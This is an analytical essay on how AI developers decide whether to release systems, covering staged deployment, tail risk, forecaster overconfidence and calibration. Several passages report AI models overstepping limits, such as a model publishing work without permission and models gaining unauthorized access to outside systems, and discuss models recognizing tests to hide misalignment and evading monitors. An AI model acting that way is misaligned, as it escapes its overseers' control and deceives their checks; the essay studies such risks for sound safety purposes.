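OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap. If that were right, developers could learn little about such a system from earlier ones. The most they could do was practice for it by treating each earlier system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator that was weak by today's standards.

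OpenAI now expects gradual progress, in which each system is a good guide to the next. On this view, releasing systems, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment, makes later ones safer because developers learn from real use and society has time to adapt. A long pause could be dangerous, since the next system would differ more from the systems people had experience with. The argument depends on progress being gradual. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might restrict these to trusted users or controlled settings.

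Some evidence suggests that use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests and better monitoring from the failures that had made it pause internal use of its model for long tasks. When engineers replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. More months of the old tests might have found none of these failures. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own work, and it has a commercial reason to favor frequent releases.

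The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He criticized the rule that people should try nothing new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give such a guarantee, so the rule prevents the trials that would teach people how to be safer, and leaves existing dangers in place. Wildavsky thought that preventing specific dangers works well when people can predict them and know what to do about them. When they can't, he thought, they will often guard against the wrong thing, and should instead build up general resources for coping with surprises. Taleb also starts from the fact that people cannot predict the worst events, but he concludes that they should avoid some trials altogether.

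In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that precautions create risks of their own. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from side effects, but some people die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A rule against every action that might cause serious harm would therefore also forbid these precautions.

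The claim that ruin is infinitely bad does not settle whether to delay AI. If there is any chance that AI would help prevent a devastating pandemic, delay also carries some risk of ruin. With an infinite loss on both sides, the calculation gives no answer, and someone has to compare the probabilities. Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary natural risks can be treated as zero because life has survived them for three billion years. But that record is no evidence about the risk from nuclear war, engineered viruses or a rival's AI system. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

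Delay does have drawbacks that researchers can measure. In a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the benefit to women's health is less certain than the gain in detection.

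The trial supports Sunstein's point about the harm of waiting, but Taleb's principle would not have ruled the trial out, because a missed tumor, though terrible for the patient, does not harm other people. The researchers also tested the system under controlled conditions before recommending anything, so the trial supports careful testing more than quick release.

### Preparing society for failures

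A company's caution achieves less if a competitor releases a similar system a few months later. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) therefore want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They agree that slowing AI down can give society more time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

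In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the internet made new kinds of attack possible, such as worms that spread between computers and did billions of dollars of damage. The main response was better software, quicker repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on who could use the internet. For years, anyone has been able to get tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to good effect. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. They consider limits on access to AI models a brittle defense, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

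Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this plan has weaknesses. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they do not expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly by default either. Hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended, and governments have done little about it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to invalidate this kind of reasoning. In contrast, Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that strict limits on access would be ineffective and would damage people's freedom.

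Greater resilience raises the probability of failure at which a release breaks even. In the earlier example, where success gains 1 and failure loses 999, defenses that halved the loss from failure would raise that probability from 0.1% to 0.2% for every developer, including careless ones. But the defenses have to be in place before the failure happens. A release committee that relies on hospitals being well defended in three years underestimates the harm a failure could do now.

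### Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed

Much of Taleb's case depends on losses having heavy tails. Nobody yet knows whether losses from AI do, mainly because there is no good record of them in money. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses one of the largest collections of AI incidents, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates about 1,500 incidents from 0 to 5 on the severity of each kind of harm. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it may be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, so the ratings can't show how heavy the tail is.

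Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, instead measured errors in a laboratory, giving 10,000 factual questions to 21 models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Other AI models scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident invention. In 17 of the 21 models, severe errors were more common than expected from an exponential curve. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. Because the scale stops at 4, Wang does not claim that the tails are heavy in the strict sense. The false answers also harmed no one, since they were given in a test.

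*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Meanwhile the worst cases seemed to get worse. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over AI-generated claims that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This pattern is what one would expect if losses were becoming more heavy-tailed, but Trout and colleagues say only that they "could become heavy-tailed". They warn that the data on rates are noisy, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

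The evidence about computer security is much better, and it may be a good guide because many AI failures would spread through software. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from operational failures. Most of these exponents are below 1, which implies an infinite mean loss.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, studied more than 150 cyber incidents from 2020 to 2024 that each hit at least two organizations. They measured each incident's size by its number of victims, because insurance claims do not show the full economic loss. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.74 was a plausible fit for these sizes. Under it, incidents ten times as large are only about 5.5 times as rare. They estimated that an event 100 times the size of the breach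 of the file-transfer program MOVEit, the largest in their data, would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion.

That estimate is very uncertain. When the researchers resampled their data, its standard deviation was 621 years, three times the estimate. A lognormal distribution, in which the largest events are much rarer, fitted the data about as well. Early losses may also lead people to act in time to prevent later ones. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about other victims switched off their computers before the malware could reach them.

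Losses from cryptocurrency thefts are similarly concentrated. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) finds that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses it studied. It describes the losses as following a power law, although its test gave a p-value below 0.001, which would normally count against a pure power law. The losses are concentrated whether or not they follow a power law.

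Losses can't be infinite because there is only so much to lose, but the mean loss depends heavily on the upper limit. With a tail exponent of 0.74 and a smallest loss of 1, the mean is about 14 if no loss can exceed 1,000 and about 100 if the limit is 1 million. One obvious source of very large losses in the AI industry is its reliance on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments rely on models from three companies, so a fault in one model could hit thousands of businesses on the same day.

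It seems sensible to plan for heavy tails without pretending to know the exponent. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting with data from an older technology and adding a small probability of extreme failure, which experts set and revise as incidents occur. *R-BED* (2026), a stricter framework for evaluating AI systems, allows figures for extreme losses only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise calls for scenarios of what could go badly wrong. For a release committee today, the second approach is more honest, because the experts' numbers would mostly be guesses that the committee could easily mistake for measurements.

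### Whether a predicted failure can be a black swan

In Taleb's account, whether an event is a black swan depends on who is surprised by it. The turkey's death was a black swan for the turkey but not for the farmer, who expected it. Safety researchers have been predicting AI disasters for decades, but a failure they had described in detail could still be a black swan for a committee that had never considered it.

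Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, turn this idea into a definition. A black swan occurs when the plan that looks best to people, given their beliefs, does far worse in reality than the best available plan. Suppose a company believes a public release is worth 10 and a limited one 8, when their true values are −500 and 7. It will choose the public release, which is 507 worse than the limited one. By this definition, a failure can be a black swan even if others predicted it, if the people in charge gave it too little weight. Jin and Lee note that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them.

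Jin and Lee also argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They cite a proof that, in any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, some false beliefs would make a disastrous plan look best. But the proof doesn't show that a particular developer holds such beliefs, or that better information would not correct them.

Henderson and colleagues use a third category, the gray swan, for an event that nobody has yet seen but whose frequency people can estimate from the frequency of smaller events. A magnitude 8 earthquake near Philadelphia would be one. A huge outage caused by a faulty AI model may also be a gray swan, if its losses follow the same pattern as other software failures. The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update fits none of these categories, because developers already knew about the problem.

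A company that calls a disaster a "black swan" implies that nobody could have prepared for it. This is an excuse if researchers had already published the danger, because the company could have tested for it. Real surprises call for protection that does not depend on predicting the failure, such as giving a new system few users and few powers, and keeping the ability to switch it off.

### Trial and error when mistakes cannot be undone

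In the same example, releasing a system with a 0.5% chance of a serious fault to everyone has an expected value of −4. If the company first releases it to 1% of users, a fault during this trial causes a loss of about 10. If the trial has a 90% chance of exposing the fault before the full release, the expected value of the whole plan is about 0.45. The plan would still break even if that chance were only about 81%.

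This is a strong argument for releasing in stages, but two of its assumptions can fail. The first is that the trial would expose the fault. Some failures appear only at full scale, such as those that arise when thousands of companies depend on the same model, and others take longer to develop than the trial lasts. The second is that small failures help predict large ones, which they may do poorly. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions roughly indicated which models would do worse, but they underestimated the number of severe errors for 17 of the 21 models and overestimated it for none.

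The other assumption is that a failure in a small trial does little damage. An error that cannot be undone may do nearly as much damage in a trial as in a full release. During the internal use that OpenAI described, its model posted work on a public website without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied it. The harm was slight, but if the post had contained instructions for a weapon, or the weights of a dangerous model, limiting access to a few employees would not have limited the damage. In the example above, if a fault in the trial caused the full loss of 999, the trial would be worth −4, the same as releasing the system to everyone.

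Jin and Lee try to keep the benefits of trial and error while avoiding such mistakes. They want AI safety to be antifragile, Taleb's word for things that improve under stress. They propose that developers keep exposing systems to rare and extreme situations, in simulations or on a scale small enough that developers can recover from failure. Developers would use each failure to correct their beliefs about the next one. Jin and Lee measure success by whether the gap between the chosen plan and the best one shrinks over time. They admit that nobody yet knows how to design methods that reliably shrink this gap when serious failures are rare and conditions can change abruptly.

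Learning could also weaken Taleb's argument about repeated risks. If every release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, enough releases make ruin almost certain. But if developers learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total risk across all releases never exceeds 1 in 5,000. However, each new AI system is usually more powerful than the last, and nobody has measured whether this raises the risk faster than experience lowers it.

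## Are the people who decide overconfident?

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from a bad estimate, but someone still has to estimate how likely each stage is to go wrong. An overconfident committee may put the risk below the break-even probability when it is actually higher. Psychologists have studied overconfidence since the 1960s, mostly by giving students quizzes, and they still disagree about how common it is. The evidence about AI comes from forecasters and outside reviewers, because AI companies have not published records of how well their release committees judge risk.

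### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking one's own performance is better than it is. Professional golfers, for example, typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55% (Collins, *Overconfident about overconfidence*). Overplacement is wrongly thinking one is better than other people, and may explain why 93% of American drivers rate themselves above average. Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is right.

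A release committee could be overconfident in three ways. It might think its tests catch 95% of serious faults when they catch 70%, which is overestimation. It might wrongly believe that its safety work is better than its rivals', which is overplacement and would make racing them easier to justify. Or it might say that the chance of failure is certainly below 0.1% when the evidence can't rule out 2%, which is overprecision. Evidence of one error is weak evidence of another. Collins points out in *Overconfidence* that most drivers' belief that they are better than average does not show that overconfidence led an executive into a disastrous merger.

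The errors can even go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. They suggest that people have imperfect information about how they did, and even less about how others did, so they fall back on what they expected.

Suppose a student expects a typical score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone gets 2. She isn't sure which of her answers were right, so she guesses that she got 3. She knows less about her classmates' answers, so she guesses that they got 4. She has overestimated herself and still thinks she is below average. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 8, she might guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others. She could make all these mistakes without wanting to think well of herself.

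Showing that a powerful AI system is safe is hard, so Moore and Healy's account predicts that developers will overestimate how well they have done it but think their rivals have done it better. If several companies each think they are the most careful, motivated reasoning is a likelier explanation than this account. Moore and Healy found overprecision, which is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, more persistent than overestimating one's performance or one's standing relative to others. Overprecision is probably also the error that matters most for rare disasters.

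### How researchers measure calibration

Researchers need many forecasts from a person to tell whether that person is overconfident. They check the forecasts' calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated committee gives 100 events a 10% chance each, about 10 of them should occur.

If 5% of releases fail, someone who gives every release a 5% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous release from a safe one. Researchers therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does.

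To test whether people are overconfident about quantities such as a cost or a date, researchers ask them for a range. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had business students give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answers to factual questions. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the true answer, but 426 did.

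Experienced executives may do no better. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) covers ten years of surveys in which chief financial officers of US companies predicted stock market returns. The actual return fell within their 80% confidence ranges only 36% of the time. But predicting the market is notoriously hard and not really their job. An engineer predicting how a familiar kind of software will behave might do much better.

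The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that much apparent overconfidence came from how researchers chose their questions. In *Probabilistic mental models* (1991), he, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people which of two German cities was larger, and how sure they were. When the researchers picked pairs at random, average confidence was close to the share of correct answers. On a typical general knowledge test, which tends to include many trick questions, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Yet people were roughly right about how many of the test questions they had answered correctly. Gigerenzer thought it a mistake to compare confidence in a single answer with a frequency, because they are different things.

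His point about trick questions applies to AI releases. Anyone who studies only famous failures, such as the GPT-4o update, has picked cases where confidence was misplaced. A fair test would also include all the releases that went as expected.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in *Simultaneous over- and underconfidence* (1994) that random error in people's judgments can look like overconfidence. Suppose that, of 1,000 releases, 500 have a 1% chance of failing and 500 have a 10% chance, and that a reviewer mistakes 20% of each group for the other.

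| Reviewer's estimate | Releases with a true risk of 1% | Releases with a true risk of 10% | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 100 | 14 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 100 | 400 | 41 | 8.2% |

The same judgments can seem overconfident or underconfident, depending on how a researcher sorts them. The reviewer's average estimate is 5.5%, which matches the true average, but the releases he rated at 1% fail nearly three times as often as he said, so he looks overconfident. If the researcher instead groups the releases by true risk, the reviewer's average estimate for those with a true risk of 1% is 2.8%, and he looks too cautious.

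This is a good objection to some claims about human psychology, but when the reviewer says 1%, the committee should still plan for 2.8%, whether the error comes from bias or from random slips.

These objections also explain only some of the evidence for overconfidence. *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports experiments designed to separate real bias from the statistical effect. People showed little general overconfidence when they chose between two answers, but a lot when they gave a range for the answer. Estimating how much harm a release could do is closer to giving a range. However, none of these studies tested people estimating the risk of software they know well.

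### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides more direct evidence about how well people predict what AI systems can do. It describes a contest held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that helped other people forecast better.

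By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

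These forecasts were badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence of general overconfidence than they seem. The AI questions all depended on how fast the field would advance, so a single wrong assumption about that could make every answer wrong. The participants also made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out, and most of them did not work at an AI company.

Nobody can yet check forecasts on the most serious question, whether AI will cause human extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so at least one group must be badly wrong. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

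In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy about once a month. Repeated surveys are better than a single tournament for studying calibration, because researchers can see whether experts correct their errors or repeat them. The panel has not yet run long enough to show much about this.

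People closer to the leading companies have also been surprised recently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

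The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized. These are a few people's remarks, and those who had guessed correctly had less reason to announce it. Still, these people are well informed and think about AI progress for a living, and they erred in the same direction as the tournament's forecasters.

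Whether a committee overestimates or underestimates a model matters because many arguments for release depend on what the model cannot do. If the committee thinks a model is too weak to get around its monitors, it will worry less about whether the model would try. Underestimating the model also makes the benefits of release look smaller, which should make the committee more cautious, but the two effects need not cancel out. A model that is slightly better than expected may be only slightly more useful, yet able to do something dangerous that a weaker model could not.

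The recent record suggests that developers should allow for a system being more capable than they think, though they can't determine from it how much more.

### An outside check on Anthropic's assurance

Outsiders rarely get to examine a developer's confidence in detail, but METR has examined Anthropic's. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with several weaker claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained them.

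Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of hidden misalignment before testing. Three checks find nothing, and each clean result is three times as likely if the model is aligned as it is if the model is misaligned. If the checks are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.6%. If the same flaw would fool all three, for example because the model recognizes tests and behaves well in them, they count as only one check, and the chance is 12.5%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

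In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

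METR was in effect accusing Anthropic of overprecision. It agreed with Anthropic's estimate but thought the evidence did not justify so much confidence in it. Overprecision can change a decision even when everyone agrees on the best guess. Suppose a release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1%, and a committee's best guess is 0.05%. If there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and the true risk is 2%, the overall chance of disaster is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.25%. That is above the threshold, so the committee should not release the system, even though its best guess is below it.

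Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback did not change its conclusions. METR's agreement that the risk is low is only a second opinion, and it could also be wrong. No catastrophe has occurred since July, but that would be likely even if the risk were several times higher than both groups believe.

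METR's main reason for agreeing also depends on judging how capable the models are, which people have recently got wrong. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

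Anthropic has raised some of its own risk ratings. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low". This may just reflect more powerful models. According to the post, Anthropic also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests. This change is more telling because it concerned a past assessment, which the company had made without noticing the gap. Over many reports, a well-calibrated company should find that its past ratings were too high about as often as too low, but Anthropic has published too few for anyone to see a pattern.

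Preparing for an outside review can expose errors before the review begins. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering files for an outside review by METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first count was too low, but the larger search suggests it was close.

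Outside reviewers still see only what companies let them see. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't check most of the reasoning behind them, so they have to trust METR's calibration instead of Anthropic's.

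### The optimizer's curse

A committee can be too confident in a model even if its members are perfectly calibrated about each test. *The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) shows that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value from several, that estimate is usually too high, even if each option's estimate was unbiased before they chose.

Suppose that ten candidate models are equally safe and each deserves 80 points on a safety test, but the scores contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Any one score has a 7% chance of being more than 3 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten is that high is about 50%. On average, the highest score is about 83, so the committee will think that the winning model is 3 points safer than it is. The average overstatement is about 1 point with two candidates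 and about 5 points with 100.

The same thing happens when a company sets a pass mark and keeps making new versions until one passes. If the pass mark is 84, each of these models has a 2.3% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 21%.

Safety scores contain a lot of noise. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, results can change with minor design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. Anthropic also points out that calling one model safer than another means only that it scored better on tests someone built.

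Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before testing. If the candidates' true safety has a variance of τ² and the errors in the scores have a variance of σ², then

best estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − average)

The committee should treat half of the winner's lead as real if the true differences between models are as large as the errors in their scores, and none of it if the models are equally safe. When every model has had the same amount of testing, this correction doesn't change which one comes first, but it can show that even the best one isn't safe enough to release. When some models have had less testing, their scores are noisier, so one of them is more likely to come first by luck, and the correction reduces its score the most.

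A simpler remedy is to retest the winner on new questions. Luck on the first test will not inflate the new score, but any flaw the two tests share will still affect it.

The curse affects only the scores that a company uses to choose a model. For the HH version of GPT-4o, those were the user ratings. If a company picks the most useful model and then checks whether it is safe, luck in the safety test has less influence. But engineers who keep adjusting a model until its safety scores improve are choosing on those scores, even if they never compare finished models.

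### How a committee could keep a calibration record

No published records compare release committees' predictions with outcomes, so any claim that these committees are overconfident is inferred from evidence about other groups. The closest thing to such a record is OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual rates of bad replies, but it tests a prediction method, not the committee's judgment.

Keeping a record would be fairly simple. Before each decision, every committee member would privately write down the probability of a few specific events, such as the company withdrawing the update within 30 days or monitoring finding the model taking a forbidden action within 90 days. Someone outside the product team would store the forecasts so that nobody could edit them, and later record what happened. The record would have to include the uneventful releases, for the reason Gigerenzer gave. Forecasts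 for systems the committee rejected would mostly go unchecked, unless the company used those systems internally.

Such a record could be informative within a few years. If a committee gives each of 200 events a 5% chance, about 10 should happen. If 20 happen, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated committee would see that many less than 1% of the time. The forecasts would need to cover different systems and problems, since forecasts about one model could all be wrong for the same reason. A company that makes ten major releases a year and forecasts four events for each would take five years to reach 200 forecasts, but could get there sooner by including small updates and grants of new powers.

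Companies may be reluctant to have the people who decide on a release write down their forecasts. In a lawsuit, a written forecast that a release had a 5% chance of harming users could become evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Forecasters who know this might write down lower numbers than they believe. A company could reduce the problem by having them forecast technical events, such as a rollback, instead of injuries.

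A member's record would be much weaker evidence of how well they forecast disasters. The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 1%. If the true chance is 1%, a member who says 0.1% scores only 0.00008 worse on average than one who says 1%. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes this error more heavily, but a committee would still need thousands of forecasts to learn whether its 0.1% was right. Without them, it would have to assume that people who judge common failures well also judge rare ones well. The tournament gives little support for this assumption, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction.

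## Do people give rare failures too little weight or too much?

A committee with an accurate estimate of a risk still has to decide how much the risk matters. Suppose a release is worth making only if its chance of failure is below 0.1%. A committee that treats a 0.01% chance as if it were 0.2% will hold back a good release, and one that treats a 0.5% chance as if it were zero will go ahead with a bad one. Psychologists have found that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. Nearly all of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers choosing between gambles for small sums, and none from AI developers.

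### Risks that people read about

Prospect theory, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is the best-known account of how people choose when they know the odds. According to the theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, w(p), instead of by its probability, p. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

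"Advances in Prospect Theory" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) models the weight people give to an outcome with probability p when they choose between gambles. The weight is p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), which equals p when γ is 1. From the choices of 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, so people act as if the loss were about four times as likely as it is.

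| Probability of a loss | Weight when γ is 0.69 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% |

This pattern would help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. It also implies that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities. If engineers cut a risk tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the weight people give it falls by a factor of less than five, so a committee would undervalue the improvement. However, Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability below 1%, so the figure for 0.1% assumes that the curve continues in the same way. In 1979 they had warned that people may either overweight a highly unlikely event or ignore it.

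Strong emotion can make people almost indifferent to the odds. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and $10 when it was 99%. For avoiding a $20 loss, the medians were $1 and $18. Sunstein later called this insensitivity probability neglect. A committee that reads a vivid account of an AI-assisted pandemic might react much the same whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But the students only imagined the shock, and some of the difference between the shock and the cash loss may arise because pain is hard to price.

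Research also suggests that a danger seems more likely when a warning lists the specific forms it could take, as Hertwig and Wulff discuss in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*. A warning that passive smoking causes asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease should worry people more than one that calls it bad for health. A report that lists ten ways an AI system could fail may likewise cause more alarm than one that gives only an overall figure, even if the total risk is the same.

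### Risks that people learn by experience

People often have to judge a risk without knowing the odds. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave two groups the same gambles. One group read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other group saw two buttons, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random. They could press the buttons as often as they liked at no cost, and then chose one for a single draw that counted. The table gives the share of each group that chose the gamble over the certain outcome.

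| Gamble | Certain outcome | Read the odds | Sampled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

The choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a release decision. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Most people who read the odds avoided the gamble, but 72% of those who sampled outcomes took it, choosing as if the large loss were less likely than it was. Psychologists call this difference between the groups the description-experience gap.

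*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined data from more than 6,000 people who made over 70,000 choices. The description-experience gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how it was measured. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. Paying people according to their choices made no clear difference to the gap.

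The gap was much smaller when both options were gambles, perhaps because each could contain a rare event and the errors could cancel out. Experience is therefore most likely to mislead a committee that thinks of waiting as the safe choice. If the committee also counted the unlikely dangers of waiting, such as a rival releasing something worse, it might underweight the dangers of both deploying and waiting.

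### Whether small samples explain the gap

The simplest explanation for why people who learn from experience give rare failures too little weight is that they have seen too few trials. If a system fails 1% of the time, about 60% of observers would see no failures in 50 trials (0.99^50). Another 31% would see exactly one failure and might put the rate at 2%, and 9% would see more than one. The average observed rate across all observers would be correct, but most observers would see a rate below the true one.

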